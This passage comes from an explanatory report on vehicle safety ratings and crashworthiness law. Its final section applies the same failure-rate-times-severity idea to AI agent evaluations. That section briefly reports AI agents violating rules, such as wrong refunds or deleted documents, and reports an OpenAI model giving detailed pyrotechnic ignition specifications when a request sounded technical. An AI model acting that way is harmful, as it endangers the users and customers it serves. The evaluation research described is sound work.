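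With an average, a high score in one stage can make up for a low score in another. If Crash Protection has a weight of 50 percent and Crash Avoidance 20 percent, 1 point of Crash Protection is worth 2.5 points of Crash Avoidance. If Euro NCAP gave five stars for an average of 80, a car with perfect scores in the other three stages could get five stars with only 60 for Crash Protection. The minimum scores prevent this, but the stars don't show how far a car is above the minimums for its rating, so Car B would get the same five stars if it had 99 in every stage.

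The two rules also give manufacturers different incentives. Raising car A's Crash Avoidance score from 98 to 100 would improve its average slightly but not change its stars. Raising its Crash Protection score from 68 to 75 would bring it to five stars, because it could then transfer the other 5 points. A manufacturer that cares about stars will spend on the weakest stage, as Euro NCAP intends.

Car B beats car A in 2026 because of both the minimum rule and thresholds that are temporarily more lenient about crash avoidance than about crashworthiness. With the same scores in 2027, each car would have four stars. In 2028, car A would still have four, but car B would have three because its Safe Driving score of 62 would be too far below 70.

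Expected harm per mile is crashes per mile multiplied by harm per crash, which neither rule calculates. A car with 30 percent fewer crashes per mile than another, but 30 percent more injuries per crash, would have 9 percent fewer injuries per mile (0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91).

Euro NCAP can't do this calculation with its points. A score of 68 for Crash Protection does not mean that 32 percent of occupants will be hurt, and 98 for Crash Avoidance does not mean that the car avoids 98 percent of crashes. Track tests also leave out the driver, who has a large effect on the crash rate. An advantage of minimum scores is that Euro NCAP can use them without knowing how many crashes a point prevents. They also make sense for crashes the car could not have avoided, such as when another driver runs a red light and hits its side. In that crash, car A's excellent brakes may not help, and its occupants must rely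 on its weaker crash protection.

### Where the scheme links the stages

Euro NCAP treats the stages as only partly independent. It allows up to 5 surplus points to be transferred between Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance, or between Crash Avoidance and Crash Protection, if this earns the car another star. A surplus in Crash Avoidance can be divided between Safe Driving and Crash Protection, but each point can be used only once. No points can be transferred directly between Safe Driving and Crash Protection, or to or from Post-Crash Safety.

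Euro NCAP's main reason for the compensation rule is what it calls mathematical stability. It rounds each stage score down to a whole number, so a car with 79.879 points gets 79. Without compensation, that car could lose a star over about an eighth of a point. The rule makes such losses less common but does not eliminate them. If a car has enough surplus in a neighbouring stage, the threshold effectively drops from 80 to 75, but a car with 74.9 still loses the star.

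Test results also vary by chance, and Ellway and colleagues describe another measure that addresses this directly. Before a full-scale crash test, the manufacturer may predict each dummy reading. Euro NCAP divides the readings into colored bands from good to poor. If the measured result differs from the prediction by no more than a quarter of a band's width, Euro NCAP scores the car on the prediction. This should prevent disputes over differences that may be due only to chance.

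The other reason for compensation is that technologies in neighboring stages can address similar crashes, as Euro NCAP notes in *Rating Review 2023* (2023), which set out the new scheme. Automatic braking that slows an impact, for example, may prevent the same injury as a better front structure. By this argument, it seems odd that Safe Driving and Crash Protection can't exchange points, since seat belt reminders and the belts themselves also address the same injuries. But a limit of 5 points keeps any such anomalies small.

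The new Nissan Leaf shows how compensation works. In November 2026 it scored 59, 58, 78 and 85 percent, in the usual order of stages, and got four stars. Its Crash Avoidance score was 2 points below the four-star threshold, so under the published rules it needed points from a neighboring stage. According to iMagazine, the car missed a fifth star because front-corner radars were not standard, which weakened its braking for crossing traffic, and because Nissan made the central airbag optional.

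With standard equipment, the Cupra Raval, a small electric car, scored 58 percent for Safe Driving, 66 for Crash Avoidance, 91 for Crash Protection and 95 for Post-Crash Safety. Surplus points from Crash Protection could cover the 4 points that Crash Avoidance lacked for five stars, but Safe Driving was also 2 points short, and Crash Avoidance had no surplus to cover that shortfall. The Raval therefore got four stars. Euro NCAP (2026) also rated it with an optional Safety Pack, which raised Safe Driving to 72 and Crash Avoidance to 77 and brought the car to five stars. Its Crash Protection score was 91 in both ratings.

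#### Pedestrians

The new scheme scores a car's front structure and its braking for pedestrians in different stages, but Euro NCAP links the two. A car must earn at least 10 of the 20 points for pedestrian and cyclist impacts in Crash Protection to get any of the 20 points for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists in frontal collisions. Euro NCAP justifies this by saying that the two kinds of protection may address similar crashes but "work better together than separately".

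The penalty can take away a car's fifth star. Suppose a car scores 78 in Crash Avoidance, including 15 points for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists in frontal collisions, but gets only 9 points for impacts with them. It loses all 15, which leaves 63. Even 5 points from Crash Protection would bring it only to 68, below the five-star threshold of 70. One more impact point, for a softer hood, would restore the fifth star.

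The rule gives manufacturers a good reason not to rely on braking alone, which is sensible given how often pedestrian detection has failed in the dark. But it also makes the percentage harder to interpret, because a car that scores 63% in Crash Avoidance might have mediocre brakes and sensors, or good ones and a hard hood.

#### Red body regions

Euro NCAP colors a body region red if it scores zero points. A car with a red region can't get more than four stars, even if it meets every threshold for five. In a frontal test, the cap applies to the head and neck and to the chest and abdomen. For a driver in a side impact, it also covers the pelvis. For pedestrians and cyclists, every test point for a region must be red before the cap applies.

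The cap is meant to prevent a car from getting five stars if testers saw a risk of life-threatening injury. It may matter more now that Euro NCAP scores each seat separately. Previously, as Ellway and colleagues explain, the adult score in a test used the worse of the driver's and passenger's results for each body region. Scoring every seat uses more of the data, but the total can more easily hide one person's bad result.

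Legs are not on the list for frontal impacts. The Geely E2 lost many points for protecting the driver's legs poorly in an offset crash, but it still scored 86 percent for Crash Protection and got five stars. A leg injury can be disabling, so a five-star rating doesn't rule out serious harm, even in the crashes that Euro NCAP tests.

#### Driver assistance

Some links address the opposite problem, technology that encourages bad driving. Assisted driving systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises. If such a system doesn't keep the driver sufficiently engaged, the car loses all 30 points for driver engagement, even if the system is optional. Euro NCAP can also withhold a star rating if false alarms or aggressive steering make a car's systems unacceptable to drivers, since a system prevents few crashes if drivers switch it off.

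### NHTSA's stars

The American star rating is much closer to a pure crashworthiness score. NHTSA combines the results for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers into an overall rating of up to five stars. It does so by averaging, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. The formula it adopted in 2008 is

overall relative risk = (5 × frontal + 4 × side + 3 × rollover) ÷ 12

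Each figure on the right is the vehicle's risk divided by the 15 percent baseline. The Nissan Murano's frontal readings give a relative risk of 0.78, or four stars. Suppose a vehicle with that result also has an excellent 0.35 for side crashes and a fairly ordinary 0.83 for rollover. Its overall relative risk would be 0.65, just below the 0.67 limit for five stars.

This formula does not include automatic braking. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program* (2022), a request for public comments, explains that the agency has recommended certain driver-assistance technologies since 2010. In 2022 there were four: forward collision warning, lane departure warning, and two types of automatic emergency braking. If a vehicle had one that passed NHTSA's test, the agency's website showed a checkmark. Manufacturers could report their own results, and NHTSA tested a sample of vehicles each year to verify them.

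A checkmark shows whether a system passed, but not how well. A car without automatic braking can get five stars, even though PARTS found that such braking roughly halves rear-end crashes. Electronic stability control is a partial exception to the separation between crash avoidance and the star rating because it can improve the rollover result.

In 2015, Congress called for crash-avoidance information on the window stickers of new cars. In 2021, it directed NHTSA to develop a rating for crash-avoidance technologies and include it in the agency's overall ratings. In 2022, NHTSA proposed adding four more technologies: blind spot warning, blind spot intervention, lane keeping support and automatic braking for pedestrians. It did not yet propose a rating system, but it discussed using stars, medals or points, and weighting each test by how much the corresponding crashes matter on real roads.

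The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, wants the overall star rating to include crash avoidance. Automotive Fleet's *NTSB Points to Flaws in NHTSA's 5-Star Safety Rating Program* (2022) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy sent NHTSA a 13-page letter on improving the program. Crash-avoidance information should have been on window stickers by 2016 but was still missing at that point.

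### The IIHS awards

IIHS rates a vehicle good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test and doesn't calculate an overall score. It gives a Top Safety Pick or Top Safety Pick+ award to vehicles that meet a minimum in every required test, so a car with a marginal result in one of them gets neither award, however well it does in the others.

The rules became stricter in 2026, as IIHS (2026) describes. The table gives the lowest rating that qualifies, with the 2025 rules from IIHS for comparison:

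| | Top Safety Pick, 2025 | Top Safety Pick, 2026 | Top Safety Pick+, 2025 | Top Safety Pick+, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overlap front | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Side | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Moderate overlap front | Acceptable | Good | Good | Good |
| Headlights, on all versions | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Braking for pedestrians | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good |
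| Braking for other vehicles | Not required | Not required | Not required | Acceptable |

The required braking systems must now also be standard equipment. The vehicle-to-vehicle test involves runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph toward a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer. The earlier version, which IIHS dropped in 2022, used only a car target and lower speeds.

By March 24, 2026, 63 vehicles had qualified, compared with 48 at the same point in 2025, and 45 of the 63 had the higher award. No minivans qualified. Many failed to protect back-seat passengers well enough in the moderate overlap test, and good automatic braking could not make up for that. IIHS's president, David Harkey, called the poor back-seat protection disappointing in a family vehicle.

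Like the frontal ratings, the awards compare only vehicles of similar size, as IIHS's *2026 Top Safety Picks* cautions.

### One rating or several

The best argument for a single rating is that a buyer needs both crash avoidance and crashworthiness. A program that gives stars only for crashworthiness can make a car look safe when it lacks equipment that would prevent many crashes. The NTSB has criticized NHTSA for this. A single figure is also easier to use, since few buyers know how to weigh a side-impact result against lane-keeping performance.

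A combined rating also pushes manufacturers to fix a car's weakest area. Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, says the aim is to reward cars that do well before, during and after a crash. This pressure seems to have limits, though. Cupra could get the Raval to five stars by selling the missing technology as an option, but buyers who didn't pay for it would still have a four-star car. Euro NCAP does require manufacturers to sell such safety packs separately and fit them to a minimum share of cars, and it expects the equipment to become standard over time.

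But a single rating can hide the facts a buyer most needs. The Raval and the invented car A both have four stars, though the Raval has strong crash protection and lacks some assistance technology, while car A has superb technology and weak crash protection. Burnett (2026), in *Three Chinese EVs score five stars in latest Euro NCAP test*, had to point out that the Raval's crash safety was not in question. The AION UT, one of the three Chinese cars in the title, got five stars with the same Crash Protection score as the Raval.

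Reasonable people can also disagree about which weights or thresholds to use. Car A has the higher average with Euro NCAP's weights, but car B would move ahead if Crash Protection counted for about two thirds of the total and the other stages kept their relative weights. Someone who often drives among reckless drivers might want that weighting. With minimum scores, the order of the two cars depends on where each threshold is set, and the 2026 to 2028 changes alone are enough to reverse it.

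Stars also stop distinguishing between cars once most of them do well. In Euro NCAP's review of 2025, 98 percent of models had four stars or more. In November 2025, 18 of 23 new models got five, and Euro NCAP (2025) directed readers to the percentages in the four categories for a better comparison. Nine of the ten cars in the November 2026 round got five stars despite the tougher tests.

Publishing the component scores beside the overall rating, as Euro NCAP does, answers much of this objection. Keeping only the stars would be a mistake, because nobody can work out the strength of a car's structure from a four-star rating. A buyer or researcher who has the separate scores can combine them in any way that suits the purpose. The separate scores therefore seem more fundamental, and the stars are best treated as a convenient first filter.

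It is also unclear whether a test has to count toward a headline award before manufacturers respond to it. IIHS introduced its tougher braking test in 2025 without making it a condition of either award. More than 70 percent of the 85 vehicles it tested from that model year were already acceptable or good, and the figure for 2026 models had passed 77 percent by March. Manufacturers may have expected the test to become a requirement, so these results don't prove that publishing ratings is enough. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* reports that the Mazda CX-5 went from poor in the 2025 model to good in the 2026 one. But Mazda had redesigned the car that year, and may well have planned the better brakes before the award rules changed.

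## The crashworthiness doctrine in product liability law

Product liability law determines when a manufacturer or seller must pay for harm involving its product. Until the late 1960s, American courts had not settled whether a manufacturer could be liable for crash injuries when its design did not cause the crash.

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits another car. In an ordinary car, the second driver would only break a leg, but this car's steering column also moves backward and fractures the second driver's skull. The car's brakes and steering worked properly, so its manufacturer did not cause the crash. But the skull fracture is an *enhanced injury*, the part of the harm that comes from the vehicle's design and not from the collision alone. The legal question is whether the manufacturer has to pay for it.

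### Two opposite answers

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car struck its left side, which collapsed and killed him. General Motors (GM) had built the wagon on an X-shaped frame without side rails. Evans's widow sued, and her complaint included a competitor's advertisement for a frame with side rails.

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a trial judge's dismissal of a suit against GM. The majority held that a car only has to be fit for its intended purpose, which does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. The judges noted that GM could also foresee that some people would drive into lakes, but nobody suggested that it had to fit cars with pontoons. They thought that any requirement to make cars safe to crash in should come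 from a legislature.

Judge Kiley dissented. He would have required manufacturers to provide reasonable protection in accidents that they can foresee but a careful driver can't avoid. He also pointed out that GM's advertising for the 1959 Oldsmobile had praised steel side rails for the protection they gave in side impacts.

Two years later, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, agreed with Kiley in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when it crashed head-on, with the impact on the left front corner. The steering shaft was a solid rod that ran from 2.7 inches ahead of the front of the tires to directly in front of the driver, so the collision drove the steering mechanism back into Larsen's head. Larsen claimed that the shaft caused injuries he would otherwise have escaped, or made his injuries worse, but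 not that it caused the crash.

GM replied that it had no duty to make a car safer to occupy in a collision. The Eighth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that people buy cars to travel on roads, which always carries some risk of a crash. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. A manufacturer that knows this can't claim that crashes are outside the normal use of its product. It can also foresee the "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car.

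This is essentially Haddon's argument for designing cars with crashes in mind, and the court quoted an article he co-wrote. It also seems a good answer to the point about pontoons. Few cars end up in a lake, so making every car float would cost far more than it was worth.

The Eighth Circuit had its own useful precedent from 1959, when it allowed a claim against Ford by a passenger who lost the sight of one eye after the driver braked suddenly and threw him against a jagged ashtray. The ashtray had nothing to do with the need to brake. GM also argued that Congress had taken over the subject by passing the 1966 vehicle safety act, but under the act, meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, which judges develop case by case.

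Most courts that faced the question after 1968 followed *Larsen*. According to the New Mexico Court of Appeals' *Duran v. General Motors Corporation* (1983), the Seventh Circuit itself abandoned *Evans* in 1977. The plaintiff in *Larsen* had won only the right to a trial. The appeals court had assumed that the steering design was defective to decide whether the law allowed such a claim, and a jury later found unanimously for GM.

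### How safe a car has to be

Under *Larsen*, a manufacturer must use reasonable care to avoid exposing people to an unreasonable risk of injury in a collision. The Eighth Circuit said that a manufacturer need not build a crash-proof car, or one that floats. To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, courts weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. For example, suppose a bracket would prevent one $1 million injury for every 100,000 cars, or an average of $10 in harm per car. Leaving it out would be hard to defend if it cost $5, but easier if it cost $500.

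The Fourth Circuit's *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974) shows how much this limits the duty. Terri Lee Dreisonstok was a passenger in a 1968 Volkswagen microbus going downhill at 40 mph or more. The driver looked down to find the gearshift, veered off the road and chose to hit a telephone pole rather than an oncoming vehicle. The impact trapped Dreisonstok's right leg between the seat and the dashboard, severely injuring her ankle and thigh bone.

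The trial judge ruled that Volkswagen should have provided enough crush space to keep the passenger compartment intact in a head-on collision at 40 mph. This standard came from the plaintiffs' experts, who had compared the microbus with a 1966 midsize Ford. Without running any crash tests, they measured how far Dreisonstok had been from the front of the microbus, found that a passenger in the Ford would have sat farther back, and concluded that she would have escaped injury in the Ford.

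The Fourth Circuit reversed the decision because the microbus should not have been compared with the Ford. A microbus puts its front seats close to the nose in order to carry more people or cargo in a short, cheap vehicle. Volkswagen had presented unrefuted evidence that the microbus's crush space was at least as good as that of similar vans. The judges said that courts must compare a vehicle with others of its type. Crash-test programs similarly compare frontal ratings only within a class. The judges cited an earlier case in which a court had said that a convertible need not protect people in a rollover as well as a sedan does, but should not be appreciably less safe than other convertibles. A court may also consider price and expect more crashworthiness from a Cadillac than from an economy car.

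*Dreisonstok* corrects a possible misreading of *Larsen*, that a manufacturer must guard against every crash it can foresee. Nearly all crashes are foreseeable, so the limit on the manufacturer's duty has to come mainly from the word "unreasonable." In *Wooten v. White Trucks*, an appeals court later described *Dreisonstok* as a course between the "somewhat-unworldly view" in *Evans* and the prospect of one approved car design resembling a $100,000 amphibious tank.

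If courts compare vehicles only within a type, however, and every van protects its front passengers badly, each manufacturer can defend its design by pointing to the others. The Fourth Circuit partly avoided this problem by saying that a manufacturer must adopt a safer design if it adds no substantial cost, but the plaintiffs had not shown that such a design existed for a microbus. The court also gave weight to how obvious the van's short nose was. That argument is stronger against a buyer than against a passenger like Dreisonstok, a minor who had not chosen the vehicle.

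What counts as reasonable also changes with technology. The Fourth Circuit thought that only an "exorbitantly expensive tank-like vehicle" could have prevented severe injuries in a head-on crash at 40 mph in 1968. Ordinary cars now earn good ratings in IIHS's 40 mph frontal tests, so a court would find it hard to say the same about a new model.

### The case against the doctrine

The idea that manufacturers should pay for uncrashworthy designs had determined opponents. Hoenig and Werber (1971), in *Automobile Crashworthiness*, called it "an untenable doctrine" and listed many decisions against it, some of them unpublished. Michael Hoenig was a practicing lawyer whose name later appeared on Volkswagen's brief in *Dreisonstok*, and Stephen Werber taught law in Cleveland. They had four main objections:

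1. The fact that a manufacturer can foresee an injury does not create a duty to prevent it. Otherwise anyone who fell off a bicycle could sue the company that made it.
2. A duty to make cars "reasonably safe" in a crash is too vague. It doesn't say how fast the car should be going, or whether it should be hitting a small car or a train.
3. A jury sees only one crash and judges the design with hindsight, although a change that helps in one kind of crash may do harm in another.
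4. Regulators can study the whole problem and set standards in advance, which a manufacturer can then follow.

They warned that this would in practice make carmakers the insurers of everyone on the road. They mentioned a California case in which a Buick hit a Ford Falcon from behind and the Falcon caught fire. The plaintiff sued both manufacturers, Ford for putting the gas tank in the rear and Buick's maker for giving its car too pointed a front.

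The first objection largely succeeded. In *Dreisonstok*, the Fourth Circuit agreed that foreseeability alone does not create a duty, and it repeated almost word for word Hoenig and Werber's remark that drivers have found just about every conceivable way to wreck a car. But the court limited the doctrine on this ground rather than rejecting it.

The Eighth Circuit had already answered the second objection. Juries apply the standard of reasonable care to all kinds of products and conduct, few of which have a precise rule. The court saw no reason to treat a car's design differently from its construction, for which manufacturers had been liable since 1916.

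The third objection is harder to dismiss. The New Mexico Court of Appeals described two lawsuits, one faulting a manufacturer because a windshield stayed in place during a crash and the other because a windshield popped out. In a third case, a jury found that Chrysler had made a car's frame too flexible, and the appeals judges observed that another jury might have found it too rigid. Engineers do face such conflicts, for example between strong roof pillars and a clear view of pedestrians.

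The New Mexico judges therefore ruled out strict liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. They allowed crashworthiness claims for negligence and, in some cases, for breach of an express warranty (a specific promise about the product). In a negligence claim, a jury would decide whether the manufacturer had taken reasonable care and could use federal and industry standards as a guide. The state's supreme court overruled the ban on strict liability in 1995.

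The federal standards are minimums, and Congress chose to leave lawsuits in place alongside them. Lawsuits can reach a dangerous design that no standard covers, but only after someone has been hurt, and engineers can't tell from a verdict about one steering column how to design the next. Hoenig and Werber were probably right that regulation is the better tool for setting general requirements, but that doesn't justify leaving an injured person uncompensated when a manufacturer overlooked a cheap and obvious improvement.

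The complaint about juries persists in the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International. According to a column there, experienced engineers first test a car's crashworthiness in a controlled environment, and an inexperienced jury reassesses it after an accident.

### Dividing the injury

A manufacturer that did not cause the crash is liable only for the enhanced injury. In the red-light example, suppose the broken leg cost the driver $50,000 and the fractured skull $950,000. The manufacturer would owe $950,000, and the driver who ran the light would be responsible for at least the $50,000.

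In most real cases, it is hard to separate the injuries a defect caused from those the crash would have caused anyway. If the driver would have suffered a head injury in any car, the court needs an estimate of how severe it would have been without the defect. Courts have disagreed about which party must supply that estimate.

#### The rule in Huddell v. Levin

In March 1970 Benjamin Huddell ran out of gas on the Delaware Memorial Bridge. He was sitting in his stopped Chevrolet Nova with his seat belt on when George Levin drove into the back of it at 50 to 60 mph. The impact accelerated the Nova to nearly 32 mph, and the back of Huddell's head hit the head restraint at about 10 mph. The restraint had a fairly sharp metal edge under two inches of foam. Huddell's skull fractured and he died the next day, although his other injuries were superficial.

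A jury awarded his widow $2,024,700 against GM. Remarkably, it also found that Levin had been negligent but that his negligence was not a substantial cause of the death. The Third Circuit (1976) set aside the judgments and ordered a new trial. In a crashworthiness case, it held, the plaintiff must prove three things:

1. A safer alternative design existed and was practicable.
2. With that design, the victim would have had certain lesser injuries, or none.
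3. There is some method of establishing how much of the injury came from the defective design.

Huddell's widow met the first requirement by presenting other head restraints, but the court found her proof of the enhanced injury fundamentally inadequate. Harvison (1977) wrote in *Products Liability* that, under the decision, the plaintiff has the burden of dividing the damages between the manufacturer and the negligent driver.

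If the manufacturer is liable only for the enhanced injury, the plaintiff must also prove the extent of that enhancement. The second requirement is like comparing two crash tests that simulate the same collision with different designs. A plaintiff with enough money could have a laboratory run both tests. But police seldom know the exact speed and angle of a real crash, and a dummy can't show precisely what would have happened to a particular person.

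The Duran case shows how demanding the rule can be. In September 1977 a Chevrolet van carrying high school cheerleaders home from a football game skidded on a wet road and rolled over. The roof above the rear door came down about 13 inches, and the door frame struck Lorraine Duran's head, paralyzing her from the chest down. Her father claimed that bad welds and missing metal strips, which cost $2.25 each, had let the roof come down farther than it should have. A jury awarded $1.7 million.

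The New Mexico Court of Appeals adopted the *Huddell* rule and overturned the verdict. On the evidence most favorable to the family, the defects accounted for about 1.3 of the 13 inches of intrusion. The family's medical expert had testified that Duran would have had only a sprained neck if the door frame had not intruded at all. But the roof of a van without the defects would also have come down most of the way, and nobody could say what harm the last 1.3 inches had caused.

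#### The Restatement

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Section 16 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, adopted in 1997, covers enhanced injury. FindLaw's *Enhanced Injuries and the Restatement of Torts Third* reproduces the text. The plaintiff must first prove that the defect was a substantial factor in increasing the harm. If the evidence then shows what harm would have happened without the defect, the seller is liable only for the increase. Otherwise, the seller is liable for all the harm.

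The two rules differ only when nobody can divide the injury, as this table shows with invented amounts:

| | Manufacturer owes under *Huddell* | Manufacturer owes under the Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| The crash broke a leg ($50,000) and the design fractured the skull ($950,000) | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| The crash and the design together caused one brain injury ($1 million), and nobody can tell how much each contributed | Nothing | $1 million |

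Both results in the second row have drawbacks. A manufacturer with a defective design pays nothing under *Huddell* because the injury is hard to analyze. It may pay for harm that another driver caused under the Restatement, although state law determines whether that driver shares the cost. The Restatement seems fairer where the defect clearly made the injury worse, since the manufacturer usually knows more about how its car behaves in a crash and is better able to produce the missing evidence.

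*Larsen* offers some support to each side. The Eighth Circuit limited liability to the harm "over and above" what the crash would have caused without the defect, but it also said that difficulty in dividing the damages was no reason to leave an injured person with nothing. The Restatement might not have preserved the Duran verdict, because the family may have failed to show that the extra 1.3 inches increased the harm at all.

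### When the injured driver caused the crash

Injured drivers have often caused their own crashes. In most states, a plaintiff who is partly at fault recovers less. If a jury held the driver in the earlier example 40 percent responsible, the $950,000 for the skull fracture would fall to $570,000. Courts disagree about whether fault in causing the crash should count when the claim covers only the enhanced injury.

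One view is that a driver's carelessness in causing a crash should not reduce the award for injuries that the vehicle's design made worse. In 1992 the Iowa Supreme Court considered a claim that a Jeep's roof had made the plaintiff's injuries worse. Chrysler wanted to use evidence that the driver and the plaintiff had been drunk, but the court held that this had no bearing on what the roof did. The Nevada Supreme Court had reasoned the same way in a 1990 case about a drunk motorcyclist and the design of a Harley-Davidson. As FindLaw explains, supporters of this view argue that the duty to design crashworthy vehicles exists because people, including careless ones, will crash. Reducing a careless driver's award would, in their view, weaken the protection that the duty is supposed to provide.

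The Restatement says in a comment on section 16 that a plaintiff's fault in causing the accident is relevant to dividing responsibility, but also that crash protection is meant for people who can't protect themselves during a crash. It reported in the 1990s that most courts admitted evidence of the plaintiff's fault.

Later decisions have not ended the split. In 2009, the Iowa Supreme Court reversed its earlier position in *Jahn v. Hyundai* and now lets juries consider fault in causing the crash. In 2017, the South Carolina Supreme Court held in *Donze v. General Motors* that a plaintiff's negligence in causing a crash does not reduce damages for enhanced injuries in a claim based on strict liability or breach of warranty.

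Ignoring the driver's fault fits the reasoning in *Larsen* better, since the Eighth Circuit spoke of collisions "with or without fault of the user". But the same conduct can contribute to both a crash and its injuries. A drunk driver who hits a tree at 80 mph has made the impact more violent as well as more likely, and the car's structure may have failed at that speed even if it would have protected the driver at 40. A court can ask whether a reasonable design would have helped at 80 mph, which accounts for the speed without reducing the award because the driver was drunk.

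In a case about a fire after a collision, a federal judge in Washington State ruled that GM could not use the driver's fault in causing the crash to reduce the damages. But the jury could consider whether he had been too drunk to get out once the fire had started, because that happened after the crash and directly affected the burns.

### Crashworthy code

Software also fails in ways that its makers can foresee but not entirely prevent. In *Crashworthy Code*, Choi (2019) proposes applying the *Larsen* approach to software-controlled machines, such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and networked medical devices. Their manufacturers would be liable for failing to build in reasonable fault tolerance (techniques that keep a system safe after part of it fails), not merely for an error in the code.

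Suppose a robotic lawn mower's main program freezes while the blade is spinning. A simple independent timer could stop the blade if the program does not send it a signal every tenth of a second. Without the timer, someone who walks up to the mower a few seconds later may lose a toe. Under Choi's proposal, a court would ask whether the programmers should have included the timer, not whether they should have found the bug.

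Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell, describes three positions in the debate that Choi was joining. One camp wants companies to pay for all accidents that their autonomous software causes, through strict liability or no-fault insurance. Another fears that heavy liability would keep useful products off the market, and often wants legal immunity combined with some government oversight. A third expects existing law to be adequate.

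Choi finds all three unsatisfactory, mainly because software is complex. No amount of testing can guarantee that a large program has no errors, and even a very careful company may release software with an error "so basic a jury would be appalled". A bad error is therefore weak evidence of how careful the company was. A jury can more easily judge whether the company used well-known methods of limiting the damage.

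Kaminski responds enthusiastically, praising the article's thoroughness and its use of an old line of cases, previously limited to vehicle accidents, to solve a new problem. But the doctrine's old difficulties would probably carry over to software. A court would still have to decide how much fault tolerance is reasonable, and Hoenig and Werber's complaint about vague standards applies at least as well to code as to steering columns. Dividing the harm might be easier in some cases, because engineers can sometimes use the machine's logs to replay a software failure with the safeguard added.

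Webb's *Products Liability and Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) also draws on the distinction, separating defects that lead to the first crash from defects that worsen injuries in the second. Choi has since written about AI more generally. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, he argues that the law should focus on the conduct of the people who design, test and maintain AI systems rather than on the technology.

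Choi's use of "crash" also changes what counts as prevention and what counts as protection. Suppose a self-driving car's main program freezes at 60 mph, and a backup system brings the car safely to a stop on the shoulder. By Choi's definition, the code has crashed and the backup has made it crashworthy, but a traffic engineer would call the backup a crash avoidance system because the car never crashed.

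## How AI evaluations separate failure rate from harm per failure

Suppose an airline uses an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to handle refunds. The agent may fail on one request in a thousand or one in ten. A failure may be a misformatted reply, which wastes a minute of the customer's time, or a deleted booking database.

The *failure rate* is the share of tasks on which the agent makes an error or breaks a rule. *Harm given a failure* is the expected severity of harm on those tasks. Their product is the expected harm per task, just as crashes per mile times harm per crash gives harm per mile.

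Evaluators first have to decide what counts as a failure. If an agent changes a booking without checking the caller's identity, and the caller is the account holder, nobody is hurt. But a thief could exploit the missing check, and a test that counts only unfinished tasks would not detect it. Such a test would also give equal scores to two file-management agents that each complete 80 percent of their tasks, even if one sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes documents.

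### Violation rate times severity

Both examples come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrow a standard formula from safety engineering:

risk = probability of a violation × expected severity given a violation

A violation is a breach of a rule set in advance, such as "charge the correct amount". A low-severity violation scores 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. If an agent commits several violations in one task, only the most severe counts, so many minor violations can't outweigh a serious one.

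Here are two invented agents, each tested on 1,000 tasks:

| | Tasks with a violation | Violation rate | Mean severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Agent B | 40 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The agents have the same risk but need different remedies. Agent B mostly needs to make fewer mistakes. For agent A, the airline might do better to limit the damage, for example by capping refunds and keeping backups.

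Like the formula for cars, this decomposition is a mathematical identity, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. But the weights are a choice, and A and B tie only because a medium violation counts exactly twice as much as a low one.

### Tests of 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. They ran each task five times.

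An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked the records of the runs against a list of rules and scored the severity of each error from 0 to 10. The researchers converted these scores into the three weights.

The most recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low to moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and high-severity violations were rare.

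The researchers' conversion may make the violations look milder than they were. The judge's instructions describe a score of 6 to 8 as "high" and give the exposure of personal information as an example. The conversion treats the same scores as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and gives full weight only to scores above 8. A leak of customer data could therefore be among the "moderate" violations.

Rabanser and colleagues also calculate an overall reliability score, which averages how consistent, robust and predictable an agent is. They leave safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves well on 99 percent of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1 percent would have a safety score of 0.99. They prefer to treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint, which resembles Euro NCAP's minimum scores more than its weighted average. High consistency then can't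 make up for poor safety. But the safety score is itself an average, so the agent in the example would still score 0.99.

### Training a model to fail less badly

OpenAI has used severity in training as well as in testing. It previously trained its chat models to either answer a request fully or refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. This worked poorly for information with both innocent and harmful uses. OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic compound when the question sounded technical, but refused when the wording was more suspicious.

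Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement. During training, the model earns a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

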